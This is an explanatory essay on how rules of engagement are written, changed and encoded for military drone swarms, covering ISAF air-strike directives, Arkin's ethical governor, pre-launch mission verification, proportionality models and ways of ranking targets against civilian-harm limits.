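# Rules of Engagement for Robot Swarms: How Limits and Priorities Are Set, Changed and Answered For

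## What are rules of engagement, and what counts as a swarm?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that set out when, where, against what and with how much force a military unit may act. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another and adjust their actions without a person steering each one. Armed forces are beginning to use groups of drones and munitions that divide work among themselves after launch, and commanders have to limit what these groups do, much as they would for an infantry company or a ship. But existing rules are written for people, such as soldiers and pilots, who can ask what an order means, notice when it fits a situation badly, and answer for what they did under it. How well the rules carry over to machines depends on what they contain, and many rely more on judgement and give less instruction than an outsider would expect.

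### Who writes the rules

Each state writes its own ROE, and a body such as the United Nations or NATO may authorise a set for a joint force. The ROE for real operations are usually secret, so the best public guides are teaching texts. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of rules that any country can adapt. According to the handbook, some countries treat ROE as guidance and others as binding commands. ROE set out what a force may do while it carries out an operation order. They do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, which belong in the order itself.

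The United States has a permanent set of rules of engagement, the standing rules, and adds to it for particular missions. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, the standing rules date from June 2005 and were still current when the handbook appeared. The Secretary of Defense approves them, and they cover all US military operations abroad, from peacekeeping to war. Their public part deals mostly with self-defence. The additions for particular missions are called supplemental measures. The President, the Secretary and the most senior regional commanders generally use them to permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise restricted, while commanders further down can use them only to add restrictions. A subordinate who tightens rules that the Secretary approved must report the change up the chain of command. Mission rules never remove a unit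 commander's right and duty to defend the unit, although the commander may limit how individual members defend themselves.

The American and Sanremo systems take opposite approaches to actions that the ROE do not mention. A US commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, unless some measure restricts it. Under the Sanremo approach, described by Cole and colleagues, commanders must assume they have no authority for an action their ROE do not mention, except in self-defence. Two forces with the same written rules could therefore have quite different powers.

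ROE are subordinate to the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, and to spare civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, for instance in the choice of weapon or by giving a warning.

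ROE may be stricter than this law but never looser. A commander may forbid any attack with foreseeable civilian damage, even though the law would tolerate some, or may order troops to disable a target rather than destroy it. The reasons are often political, such as a government's wish to keep a conflict from escalating or its concern about world opinion.

Cole and colleagues include a model checklist that sets out, in order, the questions of law, ROE and planning for a planned attack. The planner first asks whether the ROE authorise the attack, then whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list. Next, the planner considers how the target contributes to the enemy's military action and what advantage destroying it would bring. If the attack is likely to harm civilians, the planner asks whether the ROE permit that, whether another target would bring the same advantage at less risk,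 and whether the force has taken every feasible precaution and given a warning where it can. The last question is whether the harm would be excessive. Anyone with the right documents can look up the answers to the opening questions, but to answer the last one a person has to weigh lives against military gain, which have no common unit. Even if the attack passes every check, the planner must keep watching and reassess if circumstances change.

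### Limits that already vary by place and time

Several controls that people loosely attribute to ROE come from separate companion instruments, which change far more often. The simplest is the weapons control status, used by air defence units. The Department of the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a US manual on defence against drones, lists three settings for it. Under "weapons free", troops may fire at any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at drones that they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order from a superior.

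"Free" and "tight" differ in how they treat unknown aircraft: with the same aircraft and the same information about it, troops may shoot it down under "free" but not under "tight". A commander can set the status by weapon, volume of airspace or aircraft type, so a unit may be at "tight" for helicopters and "free" for small drones at the same time.

For fire at targets on the ground, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), a US doctrine manual, separates permissive measures, which make attacks easier to carry out, from restrictive measures, which limit attacks to provide protection. A kill box is a permissive measure. It marks a block of space where forces may attack surface targets without clearing each attack with the commander who set it up, though they must still identify the target and obey the ROE. A no-fire area is a restrictive measure. No fire or its effects may reach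 it unless the commander who established it approves or a unit must defend itself against an attack from inside. Staffs send out the boundaries by message, database update or map overlay, announce when a change takes effect, and are supposed to confirm that every affected unit has received it. Of all the instruments here, these measures are the closest to something a computer could store unchanged, since a boundary and a start time need little interpretation.

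A target list names what the force may attack. A restricted-target list names valid targets with conditions attached, such as a limit on damage or a requirement for higher approval. A no-strike list names protected places and things, such as hospitals, that cannot become targets unless they lose their protection. The lists and the areas depend on each other, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that staffs who fail to build protective areas from the lists may cause civilian deaths near a lawful target.

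### A rule on air strikes, 2009 to 2012

Limits on human troops also change during an operation. The war in Afghanistan left an unusually public record of one such change, to the limits on air strikes on homes. The NATO-led force there, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), issued its commanders' guidance as "tactical directives", which ranked below the ROE and narrowed their use.

In May 2009 air support for a battle in Farah province killed many civilians. In early July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, told his subordinates to "scrutinize and limit" air support against residential compounds. Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, gave the example of Taliban fighters taking cover in a compound, where troops could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for a bomb. Commanders could still approve such strikes under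 very limited conditions. The guidance was deliberately general because officials thought no one could foresee every case.

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal's guidance in August 2010. According to the public extracts from ISAF (2010), the commander approving a strike "must determine that no civilians are present". If the commander could not assess the risk, the strike was forbidden, with two exceptions for danger to ISAF and Afghan troops, whose exact wording stayed secret. Commanders could not treat earlier damage to a building, or the fact that it was unfit to live in, as evidence that it was empty. Petraeus also barred subordinates from tightening the guidance further without his approval. Some troops had apparently been stricter than McChrystal intended. US officials quoted in The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* spoke of concern that troops had avoided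 air power even where it was appropriate. So although the new guidance set a firmer test for approving a strike, it may have led to more strikes in some units.

General John Allen's November 2011 version, extracted in ISAF (2011), added that troops were to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, every compound was a civilian structure and every inhabited place had civilians in it, "until otherwise apparent". These presumptions set a default for unknown cases, much as "weapons tight" does for unknown aircraft.

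The last step came after a strike in Logar province in June 2012 killed 18 civilians, nine of them children, along with insurgents in a house. ISAF (2012) announced that Allen had banned the use of aerial munitions against civilian dwellings, except in self-defence when no other option was left. The order affected few operations. Stars and Stripes' *US agrees to limit, not eliminate, airstrikes on Afghan homes* reported that 32 of more than 1,300 air attacks in the previous six months had targeted residential compounds, and that five of those had caused civilian casualties. People who had just agreed on the order described it differently. The Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, announced that strikes on homes would end completely, while Lieutenant General Curtis Scaparrotti, Allen's deputy, said that they would remain available as a last resort and that the ROE had not changed.

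Over three years, a call for restraint had become something close to a flat ban, which is easier to write down. ISAF's share of civilian deaths fell from 39 percent in 2008 to 9 percent by 2012, according to a report that the human rights researcher Rachel Reid wrote with a participant in McChrystal's reforms. A share can also fall because the other side kills more people, and the directives were only part of the change. The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case summary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, also credits revised procedures and training. Allen and Petraeus both told their troops to follow the intent of the directive as well as its letter. In military usage, commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which subordinates rely on when the plan no longer fits.

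### Hostile act, hostile intent and positive identification

Every version of the Afghan rule kept an exception for self-defence. Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) cites a finding by the US Army's lessons-learned centre that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations.

Two terms, hostile act and hostile intent, govern those situations. The US standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that it has chosen to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Using force to obstruct a US mission is also a hostile act, and threatening to do so is hostile intent. "Imminent" is difficult to judge because, under the rules, it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Troops have to decide whether a threat is imminent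 from all the facts they know at the time.

Troops may also attack members of a force on sight if the proper authority has declared that force hostile, unless those members are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The decision to fire then depends on who a person is rather than what the person is doing, so positive identification becomes critical. The pocket cards of US troops in Iraq in 2003 defined it as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require it even for targets that appear without warning and leave a crew only minutes to act. The definition gives no number for reasonable certainty, and the level required probably shifts with the time available and how serious a mistake would be.

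Cole and colleagues state that no checklist of indicators can settle whether someone has hostile intent. They list examples such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range or pointing radar at a ship, but say only that these "may" show intent, depending on the circumstances. They also suggest finding out more by calling to the other party, giving a visual signal, changing course to see whether it follows, or firing a warning shot. These steps give a soldier new evidence to consider before deciding, but they work only when there is time and the other party understands the signal.

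Gaston interviewed more than 75 soldiers, military lawyers and observers about how American, British, French and German forces applied these terms in Afghanistan. A French commander described a shepherd on the phone as a convoy left base, "clearly relaying information" on its position. The commander said he would not have given the order to shoot, but many other forces would have. Elsewhere, US soldiers shot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow container, a type used for both water and homemade bombs. He had no weapon or bomb parts. At a checkpoint, soldiers fired on a speeding car that was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. A US officer who recounted such cases insisted that the soldier had followed the ROE.

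National law explains some of the variation. US forces interpret imminence broadly. Most European states derive a soldier's right to self-defence from domestic law, and some of their soldiers held back for fear of prosecution at home. But a narrow interpretation also carries risks for soldiers and the civilians they are there to protect. A man on the phone could be preparing an attack or talking to his brother, and better eyesight or sensors would not show which.

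### What makes a group a swarm

A large number of weapons is not enough to make a swarm. In a salvo, a force launches many missiles together, but people choose each missile's target before launch. If one fails, no other takes over its task, because the missiles don't communicate with each other.

Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web was a different kind of mass attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia and struck long-range bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators. If that is right, each drone had its own human pilot, and an order to spare part of an airfield would have gone to those pilots, even though the attack could have looked like a swarm from the ground. Ukrainian units have also used software that lets a handful of drones coordinate among themselves which one strikes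 when. A group of three drones using it is closer to a swarm than Spider's Web was, because the drones coordinate with each other.

Drone light shows are harder to classify. Hundreds of aircraft move together with no person steering any of them, but a central system feeds each drone its position step by step, as Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, points out in *Designing for Doctrine*. Enloe regards such a group as a single machine with flying parts, and wants military swarms to consist of drones that can each operate alone. Others accept central direction as one form of swarming. For setting limits, the useful test is whether the group can change who does what after launch in response to events. A group whose central computer receives reports and hands out new tasks passes this test, while a show that only plays back a script does not. The commander who launches a group that can reassign tasks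 will not know beforehand exactly which machine will do what.

### Four forms of coordination

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out four ways in which a swarm might coordinate, from the most centralised to the least:

- Central control: each machine sends what it senses to one planner, which gives every machine its task.
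- Hierarchical control: "squad" controllers direct small groups of machines and take direction from controllers above them, as in an army.
- Coordination by consensus: the machines communicate and converge on an answer by voting, or by an auction in which they bid for tasks.
- Emergent coordination: each machine reacts to the others and to its surroundings, and a group pattern results. Flocking birds do this.

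In Craig Reynolds's "boid" model of flocking, which Enloe takes as a pattern for military swarms, each simulated bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays close to them. These three rules are enough for a flock to emerge, even though no bird has a plan for it or knows where all the others are.

A central planner can reach a good solution quickly, but it needs plenty of bandwidth, and its detailed plans can fail when conditions change fast. Voting and auctions can work with less bandwidth. Emergent coordination has no single controller for an enemy to destroy or hijack, and it can work without direct communication between the machines, which leaves no links between them to jam. However, Scharre acknowledges that the swarm's specific actions "would not necessarily be predictable in advance". A commander can impose a limit on a centrally planned swarm through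 the planner, but in an emergent swarm the limit has to be built into each machine's behaviour.

One swarm may also use several forms of coordination. It might follow a central planner while the radio link holds and switch to voting when the link fails, or leave close manoeuvre to emergent behaviour while a person decides when to attack. The terms "centralised" and "decentralised" therefore describe only how a swarm makes a particular decision at a particular moment.

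### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by a person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets and no one can intervene. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It may run with a person on the loop or out of it.

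These labels are popular because they are short, but they leave out most of what matters. Writers also disagree about which loop they mean. Enloe describes a drone that flies from one point to another and back using its own sensors, and calls the person who gave the initial orders "in-the-loop". Most people would reserve that phrase for someone who approves each strike. The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

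Even with the definitions settled, one label covers very different decisions. An operator who watches a single vehicle for twenty minutes before approving a strike on it is in the loop, and so is one who has ten seconds to accept or reject forty proposed targets as a group. A supervisor who can veto the actions of one slow machine is on the loop, and so is one who can veto those of fifty fast machines, though the second veto may have little effect. A commander who sends out a weapon that no one can recall is out of the loop. But if the weapon can attack only one type of radar, in an empty stretch of sea, for ten minutes, that commander may have decided more about what will be hit than any of the others.

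Scharre describes several ways humans might control a swarm. A commander might write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, set only a task such as finding enemy targets, or adjust the goals and preferences from which the machines work out their own behaviour. Several people might also share the job, with one monitoring the condition of the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force. All three could be described as controlling the swarm, but only the third decides whether it may use force. How much that person decides depends on whether the approval covers a single target or a whole class of targets, what information it is based on, how long the person has to think, and what the swarm does if it receives no answer.

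## How is a rule of engagement written so that a machine can apply it?

A computer can apply a rule only if someone has turned it into conditions, such as a boundary, a time or a type of target, that software can test against data. In the two main approaches engineers have published, software checks either each attack when the machine proposes it or the orders as a whole before launch. Both approaches exist as prototypes, and their developers have demonstrated the limits on force only in simulation.

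### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the ethical governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan to check attacks one at a time. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the US Army office that funded the work, Arkin (2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its ROE. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set bounds.

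The governor is a rule-checking layer between the planner, the software that chooses what the robot does, and the hardware that does it. It tests each proposed action against the active rules and can block it. Because it checks only the proposed action, engineers could in principle add it to a robot whose planner works quite differently.

Each rule is a record with the following fields:

- Type: a prohibition on force, or an obligation to use it.
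- Origin: the laws of war or the ROE.
- Active flag: whether the rule applies on this mission.
- Descriptions: a short and a full version in ordinary language.
- Classification: the principle behind the rule, such as discrimination or proportionality, which the software uses to put the rules in order.
- Logical form: the conditions under which the rule applies.

The software reasons with the logical form and uses the descriptions to show the operator why it blocked an attack. The active flag lets a staff keep a large library of rules and switch on the ones it needs, much as a country picks rules from the Sanremo handbook. The design also uses the flag to mark an operator's override, so anyone who can change the flag can suspend the rule.

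The governor keeps the law, which applies on every mission, in long-term memory and the ROE for the current operation in short-term memory. Changing the stored law takes "two-key" permission, so one person cannot do it alone. An attack must clear the prohibitions in both memories, so a new ROE prohibition can narrow what the law allows, but nothing in the ROE can widen it. The same is true of ROE for human forces.

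Before the governor can apply any of these rules, the robot has to identify the objects it detects. For each object, the perception system reports a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, written λ. People set a threshold, written τ, for each class before the mission starts. The robot may treat an object as identified only if λ reaches τ. Human troops work to a "reasonable certainty" that has no number attached, but someone has to pick a number for the robot's threshold. A λ of 0.95 is useful only if about 95 in 100 such identifications turn out right in the conditions of that day.

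The checks then run in a fixed order:

1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need.
2. The target's λ reaches τ.
3. No active prohibition applies. A single one is enough to block the attack.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. The expected damage is acceptable for a target of this importance.

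If an attack fails any check, the robot holds fire. If a rule blocked the attack, the governor reports which one, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative. The governor repeats every check each time the planner proposes an action.

The robot therefore holds fire unless it has a positive reason to attack. This is closer to the Sanremo approach, where a commander has only the authority that the ROE grant, than to the American one. The "obligation" fits neither approach well, because an instruction to engage convoys would normally be in the operation order.

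For the proportionality check, the software compares the available ways of making the attack, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage the rest would cause. It then uses a table that sets the permitted level of collateral damage according to the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The developers called these values purely hypothetical. But the table has no upper limit at level 5, whereas in law some level of civilian harm would be excessive even for a very valuable target.

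Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The planner proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The target's importance was 2. The software found an option that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and the governor approved it. The approval depended on someone's earlier decision to count deaths on this scale as "low" damage.

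These runs showed that the logic gave the intended answers when it had the right facts. They did not test whether a robot could get those facts, because the simulation supplied the soldiers' identity and the hospital's location. The team stated that accurate identification in war was a major assumption of the research. The weapon data were also invented, and the runs used only one aircraft, so they do not show how the logic would work in a swarm.

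In the same project's survey on armed robots, 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young, educated man from the United States or Western Europe, so the result does not measure world opinion. The governor's ability to refuse is much narrower, since it can block an attack that fails a stored test but not one that passes every test and is still wrong.

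### Checking the orders before launch

In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School (a US Navy university in California) and the defence company Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) argue that people can answer for a robot's mission only if they understand it well enough to foresee how it will go. The school's group learned this partly from its own robot submarines. In the 1990s its Phoenix vehicle chose its actions by logical inference from rules and facts. Phoenix performed well at sea, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a finite set of steps, so they could test every possible outcome.

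In the current method, a mission consists of phases, and each phase ends in success, failure or an exception. An exception means that the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. The orders must specify what comes next in each case. A mission with five phases in a row has at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible paths, which a computer can check in an instant and a patient person could check by hand. The group forbids loops at this top level because they would make the number of paths unlimited. Lower-level tasks such as searching an area may loop, but they count as failed if they reach a time limit.

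Planners write the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format with a fixed vocabulary. People can read it, and software can convert it into the command languages of different robots. ROE are mostly written as constraints of place, time and permission, such as a zone the vehicle must stay out of, a period when an authority is valid, or a point where the vehicle must wait for a person's approval. In one of the group's examples, a robot submarine must stay 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, and must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. A constraint can apply to the whole mission or only to certain goals.

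The method then checks the orders against an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations allowed between them. The concepts in the Mission Execution Ontology include mission, goal, constraint and vehicle. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the mission applies to every goal in it. Standard reasoning software checks for contradictions and missing steps.

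Under the ontology's rules, planners can validly assign a mission to a vehicle only if the vehicle can recognise every constraint in it. This matters especially for limits on force. If an order forbids attacks near hospitals and the vehicle cannot tell where hospitals are, the check fails before launch. However, the software takes the vehicle's abilities from what people have entered about its equipment and does not test the sensors. Orders can also be free of contradictions but still unlawful if nobody included the relevant prohibition.

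Brutzman and colleagues designed four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the first three, a robot helps to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracks a distant lifeboat, and protects a merchant ship from pirates, with warnings first and lethal force only on a commander's order. In the fourth, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit the electronic signals of a warship. A robot swarm that reacts at once to the signals attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. Under constrained orders, the robots must compare the signals with other evidence about the ship's identity and get a person's permission before using lethal force. They don't get permission, so they report the threat and search for whoever is behind it.

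The report presents only the sailor-overboard mission in full and lists demonstrations of the method on all four missions as future work. The hospital-ship case compares two decision diagrams, so it shows that the orders leave room for a person to catch the deception, but not whether a tired officer with a missile warning on the screen would catch it. The researchers seem aware of this gap, since they recommend that unmanned systems pass a formal qualification process, like the one for sailors, before a commander may use them for missions of this kind.

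### Turning one rule into a record

Suppose a commander issues this rule: "Until 18:00, the group may engage armed vehicles inside Area Blue that commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. It may not engage within 500 metres of a hospital, or where civilian harm would be excessive." A programmer could split it up as follows.

| Words in the rule | Test a machine can run | What people still have to decide |
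|---|---|---|
| "until 18:00" | Clock | Whether the limit applies to the launch or the impact |
| "inside Area Blue" | Map boundary | Whether the effects must stay inside as well as the target |
| "within 500 metres of a hospital" | Map distance | Which buildings count, and what margin to allow for error |
| "armed vehicles" | Target class, with λ at or above τ | What counts as armed, and the value of τ |
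| "hostile act" | Partial: sensors may detect gunfire | Who fired, and at whom |
| "hostile intent" | None | Whether the facts together show an imminent threat |
| "excessive" | None | Whether the harm outweighs the military gain |

The limits on time, area and distance from the hospital become prohibitions, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh. If the machine's estimate of the distance can be wrong by 30 metres, a test set at 500 metres could let through a target only 470 metres from the hospital, so the record should use 530 metres.

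Arkin's own example shows how coding can change a rule. The full description in the cemetery record prohibits attacks on cultural property. The rule's logical form is considerably broader, and blocks any attack on an identified target near a cultural landmark. The change made the rule more cautious, but a commander who read only the description would not have known about it.

"Hostile intent" and "excessive" have no test in the table because both depend on judging a whole situation. A programmer can leave that judgement to a person by adding a field to the record, such as "declared hostile", that only a named commander may set. The machine then checks whether the field has been set. The commander still has to make the same judgement as before, perhaps with worse information than someone at the scene.

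The alternative is to substitute a narrower test. "Has fired on friendly forces in the last five minutes" could stand in for hostile intent, and "no civilians expected" for the ban on excessive harm. General Petraeus's 2010 test for strikes on Afghan homes was a similar substitute. Such substitutes are lawful because they only tighten the rule, but troops facing an attack that has not yet begun would get no help from the machine. A substitute is safe only if every target that passes it would also pass the original rule. A looser test, such as "uses a phone near a convoy", would have authorised killing the shepherd whom the French commander in Gaston's study decided not to shoot.

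Someone also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. In the governor, a prohibition blocks an attack only if the evidence shows that the prohibition's conditions are met. If a clinic is on no map and no sensor has recognised it, there is no such evidence, so the prohibition doesn't block the attack. General Allen's 2011 presumptions dealt with this problem for human troops. A programmer can do the same by making "civilian" the default for any building whose use is unknown, but the machine will then attack far less often, and a commander may be tempted to switch the default off.

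### When the rule is right and the facts are wrong

Critics of coded rules object that even a perfect rule will produce an unlawful attack if the machine misidentifies what it sees. Arkin replies that perception will eventually be good enough, and that the threshold limits the damage until then. A robot whose certainty λ is below the threshold τ cannot fire, but it can move or look again to raise λ.

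A high threshold helps when the machine is unsure, but not when it is confident and mistaken, which enemies work hard to cause. In the hospital-ship scenario, the sensors correctly report a warship's signals, so a high threshold would not have stopped the attack. The remedy was to require agreement between different kinds of evidence and then ask a person.

Another reply is to use machines only where identification is fairly easy. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, expect that software will soon distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones, but they consider it much harder to recognise when a civilian has joined the fighting. This reply seems the most convincing, although it greatly limits where machines can be used. A machine could apply rules about radars, warships or tanks in open country, but would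 not be used at the checkpoints and in the villages where soldiers in Afghanistan found their own rules hardest to apply.

### Can proportionality be calculated?

Another objection is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, which would be true even if machines had perfect sensors. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says that proportionality depends on context and that someone must weigh the threat against the risks of the proposed response. It expects this to usually involve some human control.

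Zurek and colleagues think that more of the task can be computed than critics accept. Their model follows NATO's procedure for choosing targets and gives each legal test its own module. One module removes unlawful targets. Others test whether a different target would bring a similar advantage with less civilian harm, whether the harm is proportionate, whether it is as low as feasible, and whether a treaty bans the weapon. The software then takes the attacks that pass every test and meet the commander's goals, and ranks them by military advantage. Because the modules are separate, a commander could delegate the search for the least harmful option to the software and keep the proportionality decision.

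The model predicts the possible results of each attack and gives each result a score for civilian harm and a score for military advantage. It then calculates an expected value:

expected harm = sum over all results of (probability of the result × harm in that result)

Expected advantage works the same way. An attack is disproportionate if expected harm divided by expected advantage is greater than a limit, p. The law gives no value for p, and programmers also need a way to score harm and advantage. They could write a formula for the scores, or train software on examples that people have scored.

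All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, according to the paper. It is much less clear whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, and reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack an enemy headquarters meeting in either one. The law allows for this disagreement, as the paper points out. The legal test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances could have reached the decision, and commanders do not have to state the weight they gave to each life. A machine would therefore need to stay within the range of reasonable judgements, but would not have to find a single correct number.

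That is a good answer to the claim that no formula could be lawful, but it doesn't provide the formula. The paper calls the scoring of harm and advantage the key technical and moral challenge, and leaves open whether a person or the system should do it. Averaging also gives a one percent chance of killing 100 people the same expected harm as the certain death of one person, though many commanders would treat those two attacks very differently. The model also allows the software to ignore results below a chosen probability, so the calculation could leave out a small chance of a massacre.

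So far, the case for coding is strong for limits of place, time and target type, but weak for proportionality unless a commander replaces the legal test with a stricter one. Zurek and colleagues accept that the commander stays responsible however much of the work the machine does. With delegation, people exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the scores and the value of p and know less about the attack in which the machine will use them.

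### Where the check sits in current aircraft

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. A check at headquarters can't work in those conditions, so the rule-checking layer has to be on board, between the planner and the weapon.

Recent American aircraft programmes make such a separation easier. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Their software follows the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that separates the autonomy software from the aircraft. One purpose is to avoid depending on a single supplier. According to the project's web page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, engineers can move autonomy software from one aircraft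 type to another in hours, where it used to take months. In February 2026, the Air Force announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that it was using the standard on aircraft from several manufacturers. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported in July that the Air Force had published the standard openly.

*Compliance by Design II* (2026), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes two tests. In February a program called Sidekick flew one of the new jets for four hours, carrying out high-level commands from an operator on the ground who could step in at any time. In April another test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software during a three-hour flight.

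The April test is a good argument for keeping the rules out of the planner. If each company had built the ROE into its own product, the aircraft would have flown under three different interpretations that day. A separate layer on the aircraft's side of the interface could apply one set of records to whichever planner was in charge. A common interface makes such a layer possible but does not provide it.

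Some autonomy software already includes a related safeguard, the runtime monitor. According to the Lieber Institute, a monitor checks the software as it runs, keeps it within limits that engineers have tested, and can switch to a simpler mode or return control to a person. Monitors work best for quantities such as speed, height and position, so they could enforce the boundary of Area Blue but not the ban on excessive harm.

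A separate layer would also help the lawyers who must review a new weapon. Many companies keep their algorithms secret, which limits what government reviewers can examine, but reviewers could inspect a small rule checker that the government owns. If the checker relies on the same battlefield data as the planner, however, errors in that data, including those caused by jamming, will affect both. Giving the checker independent sensors would reduce this risk but add weight and expense.

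Research outside the military has improved how engineers write the rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an "enforcer" that wraps around a robot's existing software. Its rules take the form "if this, then do that, unless...", and when several exceptions apply, the last one listed takes precedence. This format suits ROE well because they have many exceptions. The 2012 order in Afghanistan could become: if the target is a civilian dwelling, then do not use aerial munitions, unless the troops are defending themselves and have no other option. The format can also limit a rule to a particular setting, or give an action a deadline and a fallback if the robot misses it.

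The enforcer can require the robot to do something else instead of only blocking an action. People can add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest of the software, and the checks added almost no delay, both in simulation and on a real robot. That robot was a care assistant for patients with diabetes. One of its nine rules requires it to suspend an exercise session and call a nurse if the patient has physical problems. In a rehabilitation centre, a nurse is usually close by and nobody is trying to deceive the robot, so the results are better evidence of the method's speed and flexibility than of how it would perform in combat.

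## How are priorities set, and what happens when they conflict with prohibitions?

A rule-checking layer like Arkin's blocks forbidden attacks, but it may leave several permitted ones. To choose among them, a group needs priorities, which are rankings or weights that put one target ahead of another. Engineers create a problem if they include the protection of civilians in the same calculation, because a staff officer who changes a priority then changes the protection too.

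### Three ways to combine aims

Suppose a group can attack target A, attack target B or hold fire. Planners give each target a military value and estimate the civilian harm an attack would cause. A has a value of 10 and an expected harm of 0.5. B has a value of 4 and an expected harm of 0. Holding fire has a value of 0 and an expected harm of 0.

The simplest method is a weighted sum. The software multiplies each aim by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

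score = (weight 1 × aim 1) + (weight 2 × aim 2) + ...

With a weight of 1 on value and −15 on harm, A scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and B scores 4, so the group attacks B.

During the mission, a staff officer raises A's priority to 20, perhaps because A is about to drive away. A now scores 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 and ranks first, as it would have with any value above 11.5. The new priority has weakened the protection of civilians, even though the weight on harm is unchanged and an attack on A is as dangerous to them as before. A seemingly harmless change, doubling every value on the list, would also have put A first, because it has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight on harm.

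A strict ranking puts the aims in order, and a lower aim only breaks ties:

prefer x to y if x is better on aim 1, or if they are equal on aim 1 and x is better on aim 2, and so on

If the first aim is to minimise harm, B ranks above A, whatever A's priority. But holding fire causes no harm either, so the group will never make an attack expected to cause even slight civilian harm, however important the target. In practice this is a ban, much like Petraeus's 2010 test, and stricter than the law. If the first aim is military value, harm affects the choice only between targets of exactly equal value, so civilians get almost no protection.

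The third method removes forbidden options before it scores anything:

choose the highest score among the options that break no prohibition

If the expected harm of an attack is capped at 0.2, A is excluded at any priority. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) arrives at a similar structure from moral philosophy. It requires an action to bring at least as much expected benefit as any other *ethical* action available, so a forbidden action is not compared with the others, however useful it would be.

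The table shows what the group does under each method.

| Method | Original values | A raised to 20 | A at 10, B already destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Attacks B | Attacks A | Attacks A |
| Strict ranking, least harm first | Attacks B | Attacks B | Holds fire |
| Cap of 0.2, then weighted sum | Attacks B | Attacks B | Holds fire |

For a swarm, the last column is probably the most important. B scored highest in the original comparison, but A's 2.5 was still higher than the 0 for holding fire. Once one drone has dealt with B, the next free drone will attack A, even if nobody has changed a priority. A group with enough drones will work down the whole list, so a low priority only delays an attack.

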